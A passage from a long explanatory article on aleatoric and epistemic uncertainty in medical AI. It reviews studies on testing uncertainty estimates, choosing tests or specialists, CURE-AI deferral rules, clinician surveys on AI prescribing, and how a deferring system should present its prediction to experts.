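Omar's case also shows why misspecification fits neither label well. More data is the usual remedy for epistemic uncertainty, but even with a million more records, the best line would still be flat at 50%. Yet his outcome is nearly certain, since 99% of patients like him recover. Misspecification counts as epistemic here because a better model would reduce it, but an estimate made by comparing straight lines with one another can't detect it, so in practice it ends up in the aleatoric figure. *Position* proposes reporting it separately as model uncertainty, which covers both the error of the best allowed model and the bias that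 regularisation adds. A single "epistemic" label wouldn't show whether a prediction needs more records, as Carl's does, or a different model, as Omar's does.

### Can a rough signal still be useful?

A doctor may not need an accurate measurement of each kind of uncertainty if the figures still predict which action will work. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*. They trained 19 combinations of methods to outline structures in lung scans, scans of tumours behind the nose and photographs of the retina. In theory, the epistemic score should be better at spotting unfamiliar images, such as blurred scans or photographs from a different camera, and the aleatoric score should be better at predicting where experts' outlines disagree. The results matched the theory for most models and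 tasks. An ensemble of five ordinary networks performed best overall.

The sizes of the two uncertainty scores were much less informative. Except in models with no epistemic component, the average epistemic uncertainty was always less than a fifth of the average aleatoric uncertainty. A display that labelled each scan by its larger component would therefore rarely show "epistemic", even for unfamiliar scans. Comparing a scan's epistemic score with those of other scans would be more useful than showing its share of the total. Christensen and colleagues also tried multiplying the epistemic score by a constant before adding the two, but this did not help.

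The ICLR blog post goes further and recommends choosing whichever estimator does the task best, whatever its label. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from the training data, was the best at detecting corrupted images and had almost no correlation with disagreement between human annotators. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary network's uncertainty, so the two could serve as separate signals. But it was the only method that the researchers had trained on images corrupted as severely as the test images, and its advantage disappeared when they raised the severity by one level.

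To defer well, a system must predict whether a particular expert or an additional test would improve the decision. Detecting a blurred scan is only a proxy for this, because a specialist may read the scan no more accurately than the system does.

### Checks to run before using the labels

De Jong and colleagues warn that separate uncertainty estimates are "not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box" and describe two checks that a hospital could run on its own system. One is to retrain the system on increasing amounts of data, for example from 1% to 100% of the records, which should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric estimate level. The other is to replace a growing share of the training labels with random ones. This adds noise without changing the patients, so the aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic estimate should stay level.

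The table shows their results for ensembles with the entropy split. Each figure is the absolute value of the correlation between the estimate and the system's error rate as the data or the labels change. CIFAR-10 is a smaller image dataset, and the pretrained networks had already been trained on ImageNet.

| Estimate and what changed | Ideal | ImageNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
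|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, amount of data | 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Aleatoric, amount of data | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | above 0.9 |
| Aleatoric, random labels | 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Epistemic, random labels | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 | above 0.9 |

On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed both checks almost perfectly. The aleatoric estimate responded correctly to noise but also changed with the amount of data. It rose as data were added in the CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, whereas Wimmer and colleagues mostly saw it fall in their version of the experiment. Either change is a failure, because the images had not become noisier or clearer.

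The pretrained networks failed both separation tests. *Not Just How Much, But Where* also adds label noise and finds that pretraining changes which methods pass, moving one type of model from best to worst. Hospitals often adapt a pretrained network because they have few records, so they should run the checks on the adapted version. Passing does not guarantee a correct split for an individual patient, because the checks measure averages over a whole dataset, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge.

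A third check is to train the model without one group of patients, such as everyone with a certain illness. The epistemic score should be higher for that group than for familiar patients, and it should fall when the hospital adds their records back to the training data. The closest evidence comes from Wizgall and colleagues, who trained models on white wines and tested whether the epistemic score was higher for red ones. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen red wine scores higher than a randomly chosen white one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

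The two most accurate methods in their main comparison scored 0.976 and 0.979, but red wine is so chemically different from white that a simple distance measure scored 0.982. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, those two methods fell to 0.547 and 0.534, and the ensemble scored highest at 0.666. A classifier trained to tell the colours apart still reached 0.954, so the measurements contained enough information to distinguish them. A hospital should therefore leave out several groups, including one whose measurements look ordinary individually but are unusual in combination.

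Finally, the hospital can test calibration separately for the patients under each label. Among patients labelled "aleatoric" with a stated chance of 50%, about half should recover. Omar's system would pass this test, because half of all its patients do recover. The hospital would have to divide the patients again by hormone level to find that the real rates are 99% and 1%. Passing the test doesn't confirm an epistemic label either, since predictions for a group of patients like Carl can also be well calibrated. A more demanding test of the aleatoric label is to train a different type of model on the same variables. If it predicts these patients better on new records, their uncertainty was not entirely due to chance.

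### What a wrong label costs

De Jong and colleagues give the example of a system that can't identify an object in a photograph. If the object is unfamiliar but clearly visible, a person may recognise it. If something is blocking the view, asking a person wastes time and the remedy is to take another picture. Mislabelling the uncertainty leads to the wrong remedy in both cases, but one mistake may do much more harm than the other.

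The earlier example set a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.1 for asking a doctor. If the system wrongly labels Carl's uncertainty aleatoric and the hospital doesn't refer him to a doctor, the expected penalty is 0.50. A doctor who knows his illness would have reduced it to 0.11, so the mistake adds 0.39. If the system wrongly labels Ruth's uncertainty epistemic, the hospital may send her to a specialist who has only the same measurements. That raises the expected penalty by 0.10, from 0.50 to 0.60, and the hospital may also spend money collecting records that won't help.

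On these figures, asking a specialist is worthwhile whenever the probability that the uncertainty is epistemic exceeds 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.39), or about 20%, so the hospital should sometimes consult one even when the uncertainty is probably aleatoric. The calculation changes if a useful test is available. If Ruth's doctor could have ordered the blood marker at the same total loss of 0.11, sending her to a specialist without it would have added 0.49 in avoidable loss.

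Shared bias makes the more serious of the two mistakes more likely in cases like Omar's, because it causes some epistemic uncertainty to be counted as aleatoric. For safety-critical uses, *Position* recommends checking for bias on held-out data, comparing several methods and treating the epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty. A low estimate is therefore a weak reason not to consult a specialist, though a high one is a better reason to do so.

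## What should the expert do differently for each kind?

Recent clinical papers recommend a different response to each kind of uncertainty. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, say that aleatoric uncertainty calls for risk management that accepts biological variability, while epistemic uncertainty calls for more data, an expert consultation or no automated decision. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest more data or better modelling assumptions when epistemic uncertainty is large. A doctor who followed this advice would look for more information about Carl but not about Ruth. Failing to look for more information about Ruth could be a serious mistake, as a small calculation shows.

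### What is it worth to learn more before deciding?

Suppose a treatment gains 10 if the patient responds and loses 6 if she doesn't, while no treatment gives 0. If her chance of responding is p, treating her is worth

10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6

which is above zero when p is above 37.5%. The value of information is the gain in expected outcome from learning something before making this choice.

An old drug has a known response rate of 50%, while a new drug has a rate of either 90% or 10%, with equal odds. Both give the next patient a 50% chance of responding, so treating her is worth 2 with either drug. The table shows the expected outcome if the doctor learns something first and then decides whether to treat.

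| What the doctor learns first | Old drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| How one earlier patient responded | 2 | 3.56 |
| The true response rate | 2 | 4.2 |
| Whether this patient will respond | 5 | 5 |

Learning the old drug's rate adds nothing, because the doctor already knows it. If the new drug's rate turns out to be 90%, treating is worth 8.4. If it is 10%, treating is worth −4.4, so she doesn't treat and gets 0. The average of 8.4 and 0 is 4.2, a gain of 2.2. Knowing how one earlier patient did provides most of that gain. If he responded, the next patient's chance of responding rises to 82%. If he didn't, it falls to 18% and the doctor doesn't treat.

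The last row is the first result that goes against the common advice. A perfect test of the individual patient raises the value to 5 for both drugs, since half the patients respond and gain 10 while the other half avoid a useless treatment. For the old drug, that is an increase of 3, which is more than the doctor could gain by resolving all the epistemic uncertainty about the new one. Yet a system that doesn't use the test would classify the old drug's uncertainty as aleatoric.

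Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test for the old drug is right 80% of the time, for responders and non-responders alike. A positive result makes treating worth 6.8 and a negative one rules it out, so the average is 3.4 and the test is worth 1.4. Information has value only if some possible result would change the decision. A test that is right 60% of the time is therefore worth nothing, because even after a negative result the patient has a 40% chance of responding, still high enough to treat her.

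This condition applies to epistemic uncertainty too. If a drug's rate is either 90% or 50%, the doctor should treat in both cases, so she gains nothing by finding out which. If the rate is either 40% or 30%, the epistemic variance is one-sixteenth as large, but finding out is worth 0.2 because she should treat only at 40%. The size of the epistemic estimate is therefore a poor guide to whether more information would help. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for all the purposes researchers give them, and proposes starting from the decision instead.

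Risk management also helps with both kinds of uncertainty. If close monitoring cut the loss when treatment fails from 6 to 3, treating with either drug would be worth 3.5. Learning the response rate is the only measure in this example that helps with one drug and not the other.

Waiting for information also has a downside. Hekler and Buettner note that emergency doctors may have to tolerate more uncertainty than doctors planning an elective procedure, because they must act quickly. If waiting for the perfect test reduced the benefit of a successful treatment from 10 to 4, the expected outcome with the test would be 2, the same as treating at once.

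### Four ways to get better information

"Collect more data" can mean adding more patients to the training set or measuring more about one patient. According to *JUCAL* (2026), more samples or better modelling assumptions reduce epistemic uncertainty, and more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau and Destercke, 2025) uses the same distinction to help a team decide whether to collect more cases next or add another type of data, such as images alongside text. The paper supports this idea with theory and proof-of-concept tests on several datasets.

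A doctor handling a case the AI has deferred has less time to choose between these options than a team planning a dataset, so it helps her to distinguish four actions.

**Collecting training examples** mainly helps later patients, because the outcomes usually arrive after the doctor has had to treat the current one. The total benefit depends on the number of later patients. Learning the new drug's rate is worth 2.2 per patient, or 220 for a hundred patients. Epistemic uncertainty is often greatest for rare illnesses such as Carl's, which also have the fewest future patients to benefit. However, a record that already exists, perhaps at another hospital or in a published case report, can help the current patient.

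**Measuring more about this patient** can help immediately, and it is the main remedy for Ruth. But unless somebody knows what the result means, the test only turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) calls uncertainty epistemic if we foresee reducing it by gathering more or better information. By that definition, Ruth's uncertainty becomes epistemic as soon as her doctor hears of the marker test. The doctor should order the test under either definition.

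**Consulting someone with relevant experience** lets the doctor draw on cases the system never saw. This can be quick, and the adviser needn't be infallible. Suppose a colleague has an 80% chance of correctly remembering whether the new drug's rate is 90% or 10%. Asking him raises the expected outcome from 2 to 2.92. Also asking a second, equally reliable colleague who learned about the drug independently raises it to 3.24. If the second colleague only heard about the drug from the first, his agreement adds no information. A colleague can also help with aleatoric uncertainty if he examines the patient and notices something the system doesn't measure.

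**Revising the model's assumptions** is the remedy for misspecification. In Omar's case, the hospital has enough data but fits a straight line to it. He needs no further test, and a specialist's opinion would help him but wouldn't fix the prediction for the next patient. His epistemic figure is close to zero, so someone would have to notice the problem another way. For example, a doctor might notice that patients with mid-range hormone levels nearly always recover.

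### CURE-AI turns the advice into rules

*CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) proposes five rules that connect a clinical system's uncertainty to a specific action. Each hospital would set its own thresholds and could allow an experienced specialist a wider margin than a junior doctor.

| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty is high and some of the system's inputs are missing | Requests the missing data |
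| Aleatoric uncertainty is high, no inputs are missing, and the system's account of which inputs mattered is stable | Accepts the variation and stops suggesting tests |
| Total uncertainty multiplied by clinical risk is too high | Defers to a human |
| The system's output conflicts with a mandatory protocol | Alerts a supervisor if the risk is high, and otherwise withholds its output |
| The prognosis is uncertain and the patient's recent history is too short to show a trend | Waits and reassesses |

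The main argument is that the same level of uncertainty should lead to different actions in different situations. An uncertainty of 20% might be acceptable in low-risk triage but require human judgment before cancer surgery. If a single missing blood test caused the uncertainty, the system should request that test. If biological variability caused it, the system should recommend standard care without further tests.

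An invented case shows how the rules apply in sequence. A 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease arrives at the hospital mildly confused. The system lacks a metabolic panel and recent readings from the patient's glucose monitor, so it abstains and requests both. The results show a sudden decline in kidney function. The standard insulin dose would now break the hospital's kidney protocol, so the system warns the doctor and proposes an adjusted dose. It still can't predict precisely how the patient's blood sugar will respond. It attributes this to biological variability, so it stops suggesting tests. It leaves the final dose to the doctor because a mistake could cause dangerously low blood sugar. Afterwards, it asks for a follow-up to see how the blood sugar changes.

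The rules are sensible for that patient, but they work less well for the patients in this table if the hospital measures uncertainty with an ordinary ensemble.

| Patient | Result of the first two rules | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, before the hospital adopts the blood marker | Accept the variation and suggest no tests | The marker test |
| Ruth, when the system uses the marker but her result is missing | Neither rule applies | The marker test |
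| Carl | Neither rule applies | A doctor who knows his illness |
| Omar | Accept the variation and suggest no tests | A model that can fit a curve |

In the first row, Ruth's data count as complete only because the system has every input on its list. The marker isn't on that list, so the rule stops the system from suggesting the one test that would settle her case.

The second row is odder, because the first rule is meant to request missing results. Suppose the system has thousands of records that include the marker. Every member of the ensemble has learned that half of patients like Ruth test positive, and that nearly all who test positive recover while nearly all who test negative die. Without her result, every member predicts a 50% chance of recovery, so the epistemic estimate is zero and the first rule's condition isn't met. Zikos and colleagues count missing inputs as a source of epistemic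 uncertainty, but a standard ensemble's estimate may not reflect them. A hospital could avoid the problem by letting a missing input trigger the request whenever the result might change the treatment, whichever kind of uncertainty is high.

Carl's inputs are complete and his uncertainty is epistemic, so only the third rule can send him to a doctor. That rule uses total uncertainty, which is 0.25 for Ruth, Carl and Omar. At equal risk, it defers all three or none.

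Something like the second rule is useful because unnecessary tests cost money, cause delay and can harm patients. If no available test predicts the outcome, the system is right to stop suggesting tests. But "no inputs are missing" is the wrong condition for stopping. It would be safer to stop when no available test is likely to change the treatment, and someone who knows about tests outside the system would have to judge that.

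Zikos and colleagues acknowledge that they illustrate the framework with a single scenario and have not tested it on patient data or with clinicians. They say the mapping from uncertainty to action would need revision if clinicians using the framework did not order fewer inappropriate tests or violate fewer protocols than clinicians using standard systems. A trial should also count the useful tests that doctors skipped, since a system that discouraged all testing would reduce inappropriate tests too.

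### When should a doctor depart from standard practice?

CURE-AI recommends standard care when uncertainty is aleatoric. Joshi and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite in the main text of their paper on sequential deferral. They write that uncertainty which more data generally can't reduce may require "careful interventions beyond standard policy". In their appendix, they give similar advice for epistemic uncertainty. In rare cases where it is high, a clinician may depart from usual practice and consult several experts or try an experimental treatment.

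When uncertainty is aleatoric, a doctor who can't predict a volatile illness any better may still be able to change its course. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* defines aleatoric uncertainty as what gathering information *alone* can't affect, which allows for treatment to affect it. Nora's chance of drug resistance was 30% with the pill and 10% with the injection. Switching her to the injection improves her prospects and lowers the variance of the outcome from 0.21 to 0.09.

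The reason to switch is that the alternative is worth more, not that its variance is lower. A drug that led to resistance in 90% of patients would also have a variance of 0.09. High variance under the standard treatment doesn't show that a better treatment exists, either. If the old drug has a known response rate of 50%, treating is worth 2. An alternative with a known rate of 70% is worth 5.2, and one with a known rate of 40% is worth 0.4. The doctor should switch to the first alternative but not the second, even though the old drug's variance is the same in both comparisons. She can't make this choice from the figures that Joshi and colleagues' system gives her, because they assume that she follows standard practice.

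Epistemic uncertainty can be a reason to try an untested treatment, because it might be much better than anyone knows and using it is a way to find out. Suppose no established treatment exists, and an experimental drug has a response rate of either 60% or 10%, with equal odds. The first patient has a 35% chance of responding, so treating him is worth −0.4, slightly worse than leaving him untreated. But if he responds, the next patient's chance rises to 53%, and treating her is worth about 2.5. If he doesn't, the doctor can leave her untreated. On average, each later patient gains 0.86 from what the doctor learned by treating the first.

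This sum looks favourable because it adds up the outcomes of different people. The first patient bears an expected loss so that others can gain, and a doctor has no right to make that trade for him. The patient would have to consent after hearing how weak the evidence is, and an independent ethics review should approve the plan if its purpose is to learn something for others. If an effective standard treatment exists, the experimental one also has to be compared with it, which makes the first patient's expected loss larger. Joshi and colleagues' discussion of ethics covers experts whose decisions may be biased, but not these limits.

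The calculation changes if the patient himself can benefit from what the doctor learns. Suppose he has a chronic illness and needs two courses of treatment, and that anyone who responds once will respond again. The first course is still worth −0.4. The doctor gives the second only if the first worked, which adds 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, so the whole plan is worth 3.1. This result doesn't depend on epistemic uncertainty about the drug. Even if everyone knew that the response rate was exactly 35%, the first course would still show whether this patient responds. The calculation does assume that a failed course leaves no lasting harm, which isn't always true of HIV treatment, because a failed course may leave the patient with a resistant virus.

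An epistemic label is a particularly weak reason to try an experimental treatment, because it describes a gap in the system's information. Carl's hospital has almost no records of his illness, but a specialist centre elsewhere may have treated hundreds of patients with a well-tested drug. Consulting experts, which Joshi and colleagues mention alongside experimental treatment, should therefore come first. There is a case for an experiment only if the experts also lack the relevant knowledge.

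CURE-AI's rule for departing from a protocol depends on risk, whatever the kind of uncertainty. If following the protocol might endanger the patient, the system flags the conflict, and a clinician decides whether to override the protocol. Risk seems a better trigger than either kind of uncertainty, but the rule is inconsistent about which risk it means. Its explanation refers to the risk of following the protocol, while its formula uses the risk of the system's own output.

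### Looking something up, asking or deferring

AI agents built on language models face a similar choice, often many times in one task. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* classes an ambiguous request as aleatoric uncertainty, which the agent should resolve by asking the user. It classes missing knowledge as epistemic uncertainty, which the agent should handle by looking the fact up or deferring. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore a reason for an agent to ask a question, whereas under CURE-AI's second rule it is a reason to stop requesting tests. The advice differs because a user can usually clarify her request but can't predict how a patient's body will respond to insulin.

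A more reliable guide is who or what has the missing information. Suppose a doctor asks an agent to work out a dose for a patient. If she forgot to mention the patient's age, the agent should ask her. If the agent doesn't know how the drug interacts with another one, it should check a drug database. If the evidence conflicts and the illness is rare, the agent should hand the decision to a specialist. The survey also covers unreliable sources, such as two search results that contradict each other. The contradiction looks like noise to the agent, but the agent can often reduce it by repeating the query or checking another source.

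Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty can lead the agent to the wrong choice. A deployed language model is normally a single model. The survey explains that treating it as the only plausible model sets the epistemic part of the entropy split to zero, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric even when the model lacks a fact. An agent that relied on this split would keep asking the user about things it should have looked up.

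The survey describes a method by Deng and colleagues for choosing which question an agent asks. It picks the question expected to reveal the most about what the user wants, and asks it only if the expected information is worth the interruption. The choice depends on what counts as information. Suppose the patient is equally likely to want tablets or liquid, and has a 10% chance of being a child. Asking about the form yields 1 bit of information and asking about age only 0.47 bits, but a mistake about age could lead to an overdose. The method works well if it counts only information that affects the decision, as a value-of-information calculation does.

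Timing matters as much as the choice of question. The survey also reports an argument by Zhang and colleagues against the usual practice of intervening when the predicted risk of failure passes a threshold. They propose estimating how much intervening now would improve the outcome. If there is a 30% chance that an agent has chosen the wrong dose, that risk may be the same before and after the patient takes the medicine, but asking the doctor can prevent the mistake only beforehand. For irreversible actions, a designer can also require the agent to get permission first, which protects the patient even if the agent's uncertainty estimate is wrong.

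### Matching the action to the situation

The table brings together the choices for doctors, hospitals and agents. In each row, the action is worthwhile only if the condition holds.

| Situation | Action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar patients, with varying outcomes | Test this patient further | A possible result would change the treatment, and someone can interpret it |
| Many similar patients, and no useful test | Choose the treatment with the best expected outcome and prepare for failure | Monitoring or a backup plan would limit the harm |
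| Few similar patients in the system's records | Consult someone who has treated the illness | The adviser has experience that the system lacks, and can answer in time |
| Few similar patients in anyone's records | Collect more examples | Enough later patients will benefit |
| A pattern in the records that the model can't represent | Revise the model's assumptions | The new model predicts better on new records |
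| A standard treatment that often fails | Switch to an established alternative | Evidence shows a better expected outcome for patients like this one |
| No effective established treatment | Consider an experimental treatment | Experts know of nothing better, the patient consents, and independent reviewers approve any research |
| An ambiguous request to an agent | Ask the user | The user knows the answer, and it would change what the agent does |
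| A fact that the agent lacks | Look it up | A reliable source contains it |
| A decision that neither the user nor a source can settle | Defer to an expert | The expert is likely to do better, and the agent has not yet taken an irreversible step |

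## What should the system show the expert when it defers?

A doctor needs to know why the system gave her a case to choose sensibly between ordering a test, calling a specialist and accepting the uncertainty. Designers can choose from five main formats, and the table shows what Carl's doctor would see under each.

| Format | What Carl's doctor sees | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
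| Bare handover | "The system defers to you" | No prediction can mislead her | She can't tell whether to look for a test or a specialist |
| Stated reason | "The system has no outcomes for patients with this illness" | It points her to a remedy | A wrong reason points her to the wrong remedy |
| Recommendation marked uncertain | "Start treatment (low confidence)" | It is quick to use and keeps whatever the prediction is worth | She may follow it despite the warning |
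| Competing options | "Recovery 50%, death 50%" | It shows how close the options are | Ruth's doctor would see the same numbers |
| Case data alone | His history and test results | She forms her own view | She loses anything useful the system had worked out |

A designer can also combine formats, for example by adding a stated reason to any of the others.

### What prescribing clinicians say they want

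*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who are authorized to prescribe drugs. It asked about AI agents that prescribe without a clinician's approval. A US bill, H.R. 238, would allow AI systems to qualify as prescribers, and Utah is running a pilot in which an agent handles prescription renewals for 192 drugs.

At most 5% of the clinicians supported letting an agent write new prescriptions without sign-off, and even for refills of low-risk drugs for uncomplicated patients, only 23.5% did. About two thirds (67.4%) would not permit an agent to prescribe at all unless it passed low-confidence cases to a clinician. On a five-point safety scale, where 3 meant as safe as an agent that never defers, they gave an agent with calibrated confidence 3.71 and one with uncalibrated confidence 2.06, so they considered deferral based on unreliable confidence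 less safe than no deferral.

LaRocco and colleagues then described two cases that an agent had passed to the clinician because of low confidence. In one, more than one drug was defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour any of them. In the other, the training data contained few patients with that profile. They gave the cause of the low confidence in each case but didn't use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

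Most respondents (59.8%) said that the two cases needed fundamentally different approaches. Another 9.8% saw minor differences, 22.7% would have approached both the same way, and 7.6% were unsure. The next table shows what they wanted on the screen.

| Preferred display | Several-drugs case | Rare-patient case |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with relative confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data alone | 15.3% | 46.9% |
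| Any other answer | 13.7% | 16.2% |

The last row includes a single decision marked as low confidence, so hardly anyone wanted that format in either case. The shift from competing drugs to clinical data was far larger than chance would explain. But even in the rare-patient case, withholding the system's advice did not have majority support, and some respondents wrote that they wanted both displays.

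The wording may have produced part of the shift, because the several-drugs case mentions "multiple drug options" and one of the answers was a summary of competing drug options. Every clinician also saw both cases together and, before choosing the displays, answered a question about whether the cases differed. This may have encouraged different choices.

The several-drugs case isn't clearly aleatoric, either. The evidence may favour no drug because good trials have found them equally effective, or because nobody has compared them. If nobody has compared them, a new trial could settle the choice, so the uncertainty is epistemic for medicine as a whole, no matter how many patients the system has seen. A list of competing drugs is useful either way, but the doctor would also need to know whether trials have compared them.

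The respondents came mostly from one university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues suspect that people with negative views of AI were more likely to take part. The survey also records which display clinicians say they would prefer, but finding out whether they would treat patients better with it requires experiments on reliance and trials of automation bias.

### Who is responsible for a deferred decision?

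The display may also affect who gets the blame when a decision goes wrong. LaRocco and colleagues described a case in which an agent prescribes a new drug and the patient has a serious reaction. In two of the four versions, the agent neither reported its confidence nor passed the case to the clinician. In the other two, it did both, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Each pair had a low-confidence version and a high-confidence one. Respondents rated how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient were, from 0 to 5.

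On average, respondents held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in all four versions. The difference was least clear when the agent had deferred with low confidence. This comparison understates the clinician's share, because the average for individuals includes the patient, whom they rated lowest throughout. If each organisation scored 3, the clinician 4 and the patient 1, the organisations would average 3 and the individuals 2.5, even though the clinician had the highest score.

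When the agent had deferred, respondents gave the clinician slightly more responsibility (0.16 points) if the agent had reported low rather than high confidence. LaRocco and colleagues infer that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can make a real judgement under acknowledged uncertainty. But respondents may simply have thought that a clinician who approves a low-confidence prescription has ignored a warning. In that case, displaying uncertainty also shifts some of the blame from the hospital to its doctors, and one respondent wrote that providers who take on liability should be compensated.

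When the agent did not defer, the AI company's rating was 0.29 points higher if the agent had been confident than if it had not. Respondents apparently considered a confident mistake that nobody could check the worse failure. Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to have the main say in setting the confidence level at which an agent defers, while 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body.

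LaRocco and colleagues also argue that responsibility should depend on the kind of uncertainty. Responsibility would fall more naturally on the clinician who made the final choice after an aleatoric deferral, and on the developer after an epistemic one. The survey doesn't test this, because none of the four versions gives the cause of the agent's low confidence. The proposal also depends on accurate labels. The uncertainty in Omar's case comes from the developer's decision to fit a straight line, but an ensemble would label it aleatoric, so his doctor would be responsible for the developer's mistake. Developers would also have a reason to prefer methods that attribute more of the uncertainty to chance.

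### Does hiding the prediction protect the doctor?

LaRocco and colleagues recommend showing competing options when uncertainty is aleatoric and no recommendation when it is epistemic. They argue that any recommendation for an unfamiliar patient falls outside the range in which developers have validated the system. They add that an unfounded recommendation is likely to do harm because clinicians tend to accept even wrong recommendations from a system (automation bias).

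Whether showing the expert the system's recommendation does more harm than good depends on how often the recommendation is wrong and how strongly it influences people. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) measured both in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The cameras take far more pictures than conservationists can check, and about seven in ten contain no animal. Their system sorts the pictures itself and defers when its score falls in a middle band, which happens for about 1% of them.

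Bondi and colleagues asked 198 online participants to judge 80 deferred pictures. Each participant saw 20 pictures in each of four conditions, with or without a notice that the system had deferred, and with or without its prediction of "animal" or "no animal". The table gives the participants' accuracy. The figures in the last column are approximate because they come from the paper's reported averages.

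| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the system had deferred raised their accuracy, while showing them its prediction lowered it, so the best message was the deferral notice alone. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult picture, but the study didn't measure effort.

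The experiment did show why the predictions hurt accuracy. Without the notice, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People and the system tended to misjudge the same pictures. When the system was right, most people already agreed with it, so its prediction could improve few answers. When it was wrong, more people were unsure or disagreed, so its prediction could lead more of them to a wrong answer. Less confident participants followed the predictions more.

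These two effects give a rough break-even point. If the system is right about a share q of the deferred pictures, showing its prediction changes accuracy by

5.1q − 8.7(1 − q) points,

which is positive only when q is above 63%. Bondi and colleagues had chosen the 80 pictures so that the system was right about exactly half. Across all the deferred pictures in their test data, it was right about 57.7%. If the two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would still have lowered accuracy there, by about 0.7 points.

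This supports the concern about automation bias, but not LaRocco and colleagues' idea of hiding recommendations only when the uncertainty is epistemic. The Serengeti system deferred on middling scores, whatever the cause, and many pictures were hard because the animal was distant or camouflaged, which is closer to ambiguity than to a lack of training data. A flat prediction that Ruth will recover is right half the time, so by the break-even rule it is as harmful as the same prediction for Carl.

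Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other data, other uses or other levels of expertise. Two specialists who took the same test also did better with the notice, but the combined effects of the notice and the prediction were slightly different for them.

Later work with clinicians found that deferring without an explanation can mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey et al., 2025) tested 259 clinicians on patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For some causes, the AI showed the message "the model defers to you" in place of a prediction that was usually wrong. Clinicians who saw this message failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. Although they had confirmed beforehand that a deferral expressed no opinion, they may have taken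 it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Giving a reason for the deferral might prevent this misreading, but the study didn't test that.

### A probability may be safer than a recommendation

The Serengeti participants saw "no animal present" even when the system's score was close to the middle, so the label hid how weak the prediction was. A reader shown a probability of 50% has no prediction to follow. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested showing probabilities to members of the public judging whether statements were true. They used the answers of 1,501 participants to estimate how accurate people are at each probability the AI might display.

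The resulting curve bends upward, which is an argument against hiding the AI's estimate. Suppose the AI gives one statement a 40% chance of being true and another a 60% chance. Hiding the difference amounts to showing 50% for both. Because the curve bends upward, people's accuracy at 50% is no higher than the average of their accuracies at 40% and 60%, so hiding the difference can't improve their average accuracy.

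The best policy let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and gave people the remaining statements with the probability displayed. Its predicted accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 74.8% for a similar policy that hid the probability, and a second experiment found no significant difference between the two policies. Displaying the probability helped much more when people judged every statement, including those on which the AI was confident, raising predicted accuracy from 67.3% to 73.5%.

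It therefore matters little whether the system shows or hides a probability near 50%. These participants gave the AI too little weight, the opposite of automation bias, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. But Agarwal and colleagues had calibrated the AI on the same collection of statements. Carl's hospital has no outcomes to check a probability for his illness against, which is a better reason for caution than automation bias alone.

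Instead of one rule for each kind of uncertainty, a system could estimate whether its prediction would help with the case at hand. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing it as

P(person wrong without the prediction) − P(person wrong with it).

They prove that a system with a limited number of displays should use them where this value is positive and largest. They estimate this value from records of people's decisions with and without help.

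In a test on fraudulent emails, always showing the AI's label lowered people's accuracy from 79% to 76%. Showing the label only where its estimated value was highest, for up to about 30% of the emails, raised accuracy to 81%. Showing it for the most uncertain emails never improved accuracy over showing no labels, because uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much the label helps.

In a second test, people classifying noisy images saw a set of possible labels built to contain the right one about 95% of the time. Always showing the set raised accuracy from 77% to 85%. This result is encouraging for the competing-options format, and *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites other experiments in which such sets improved people's accuracy. But emails and images differ in many ways, so comparing the two tests doesn't show that sets are better than single labels.

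Giacchetta and colleagues' method is hard to apply to Carl, because his hospital has almost no records of how doctors judge patients like him. A simpler option is to hide the prediction behind a button, so the doctor can form her own view first. In the email study, people followed the label 96% of the time when they had asked for it and 85% of the time when the system showed it unasked. A button may therefore make the doctor look less often but rely more on what she sees, which is a risk if the prediction is poor. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, the expert also goes first, by listing the plausible answers. The AI then revises her list under constraints that limit how often it can make a good list worse.

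### What Carl's doctor would lose

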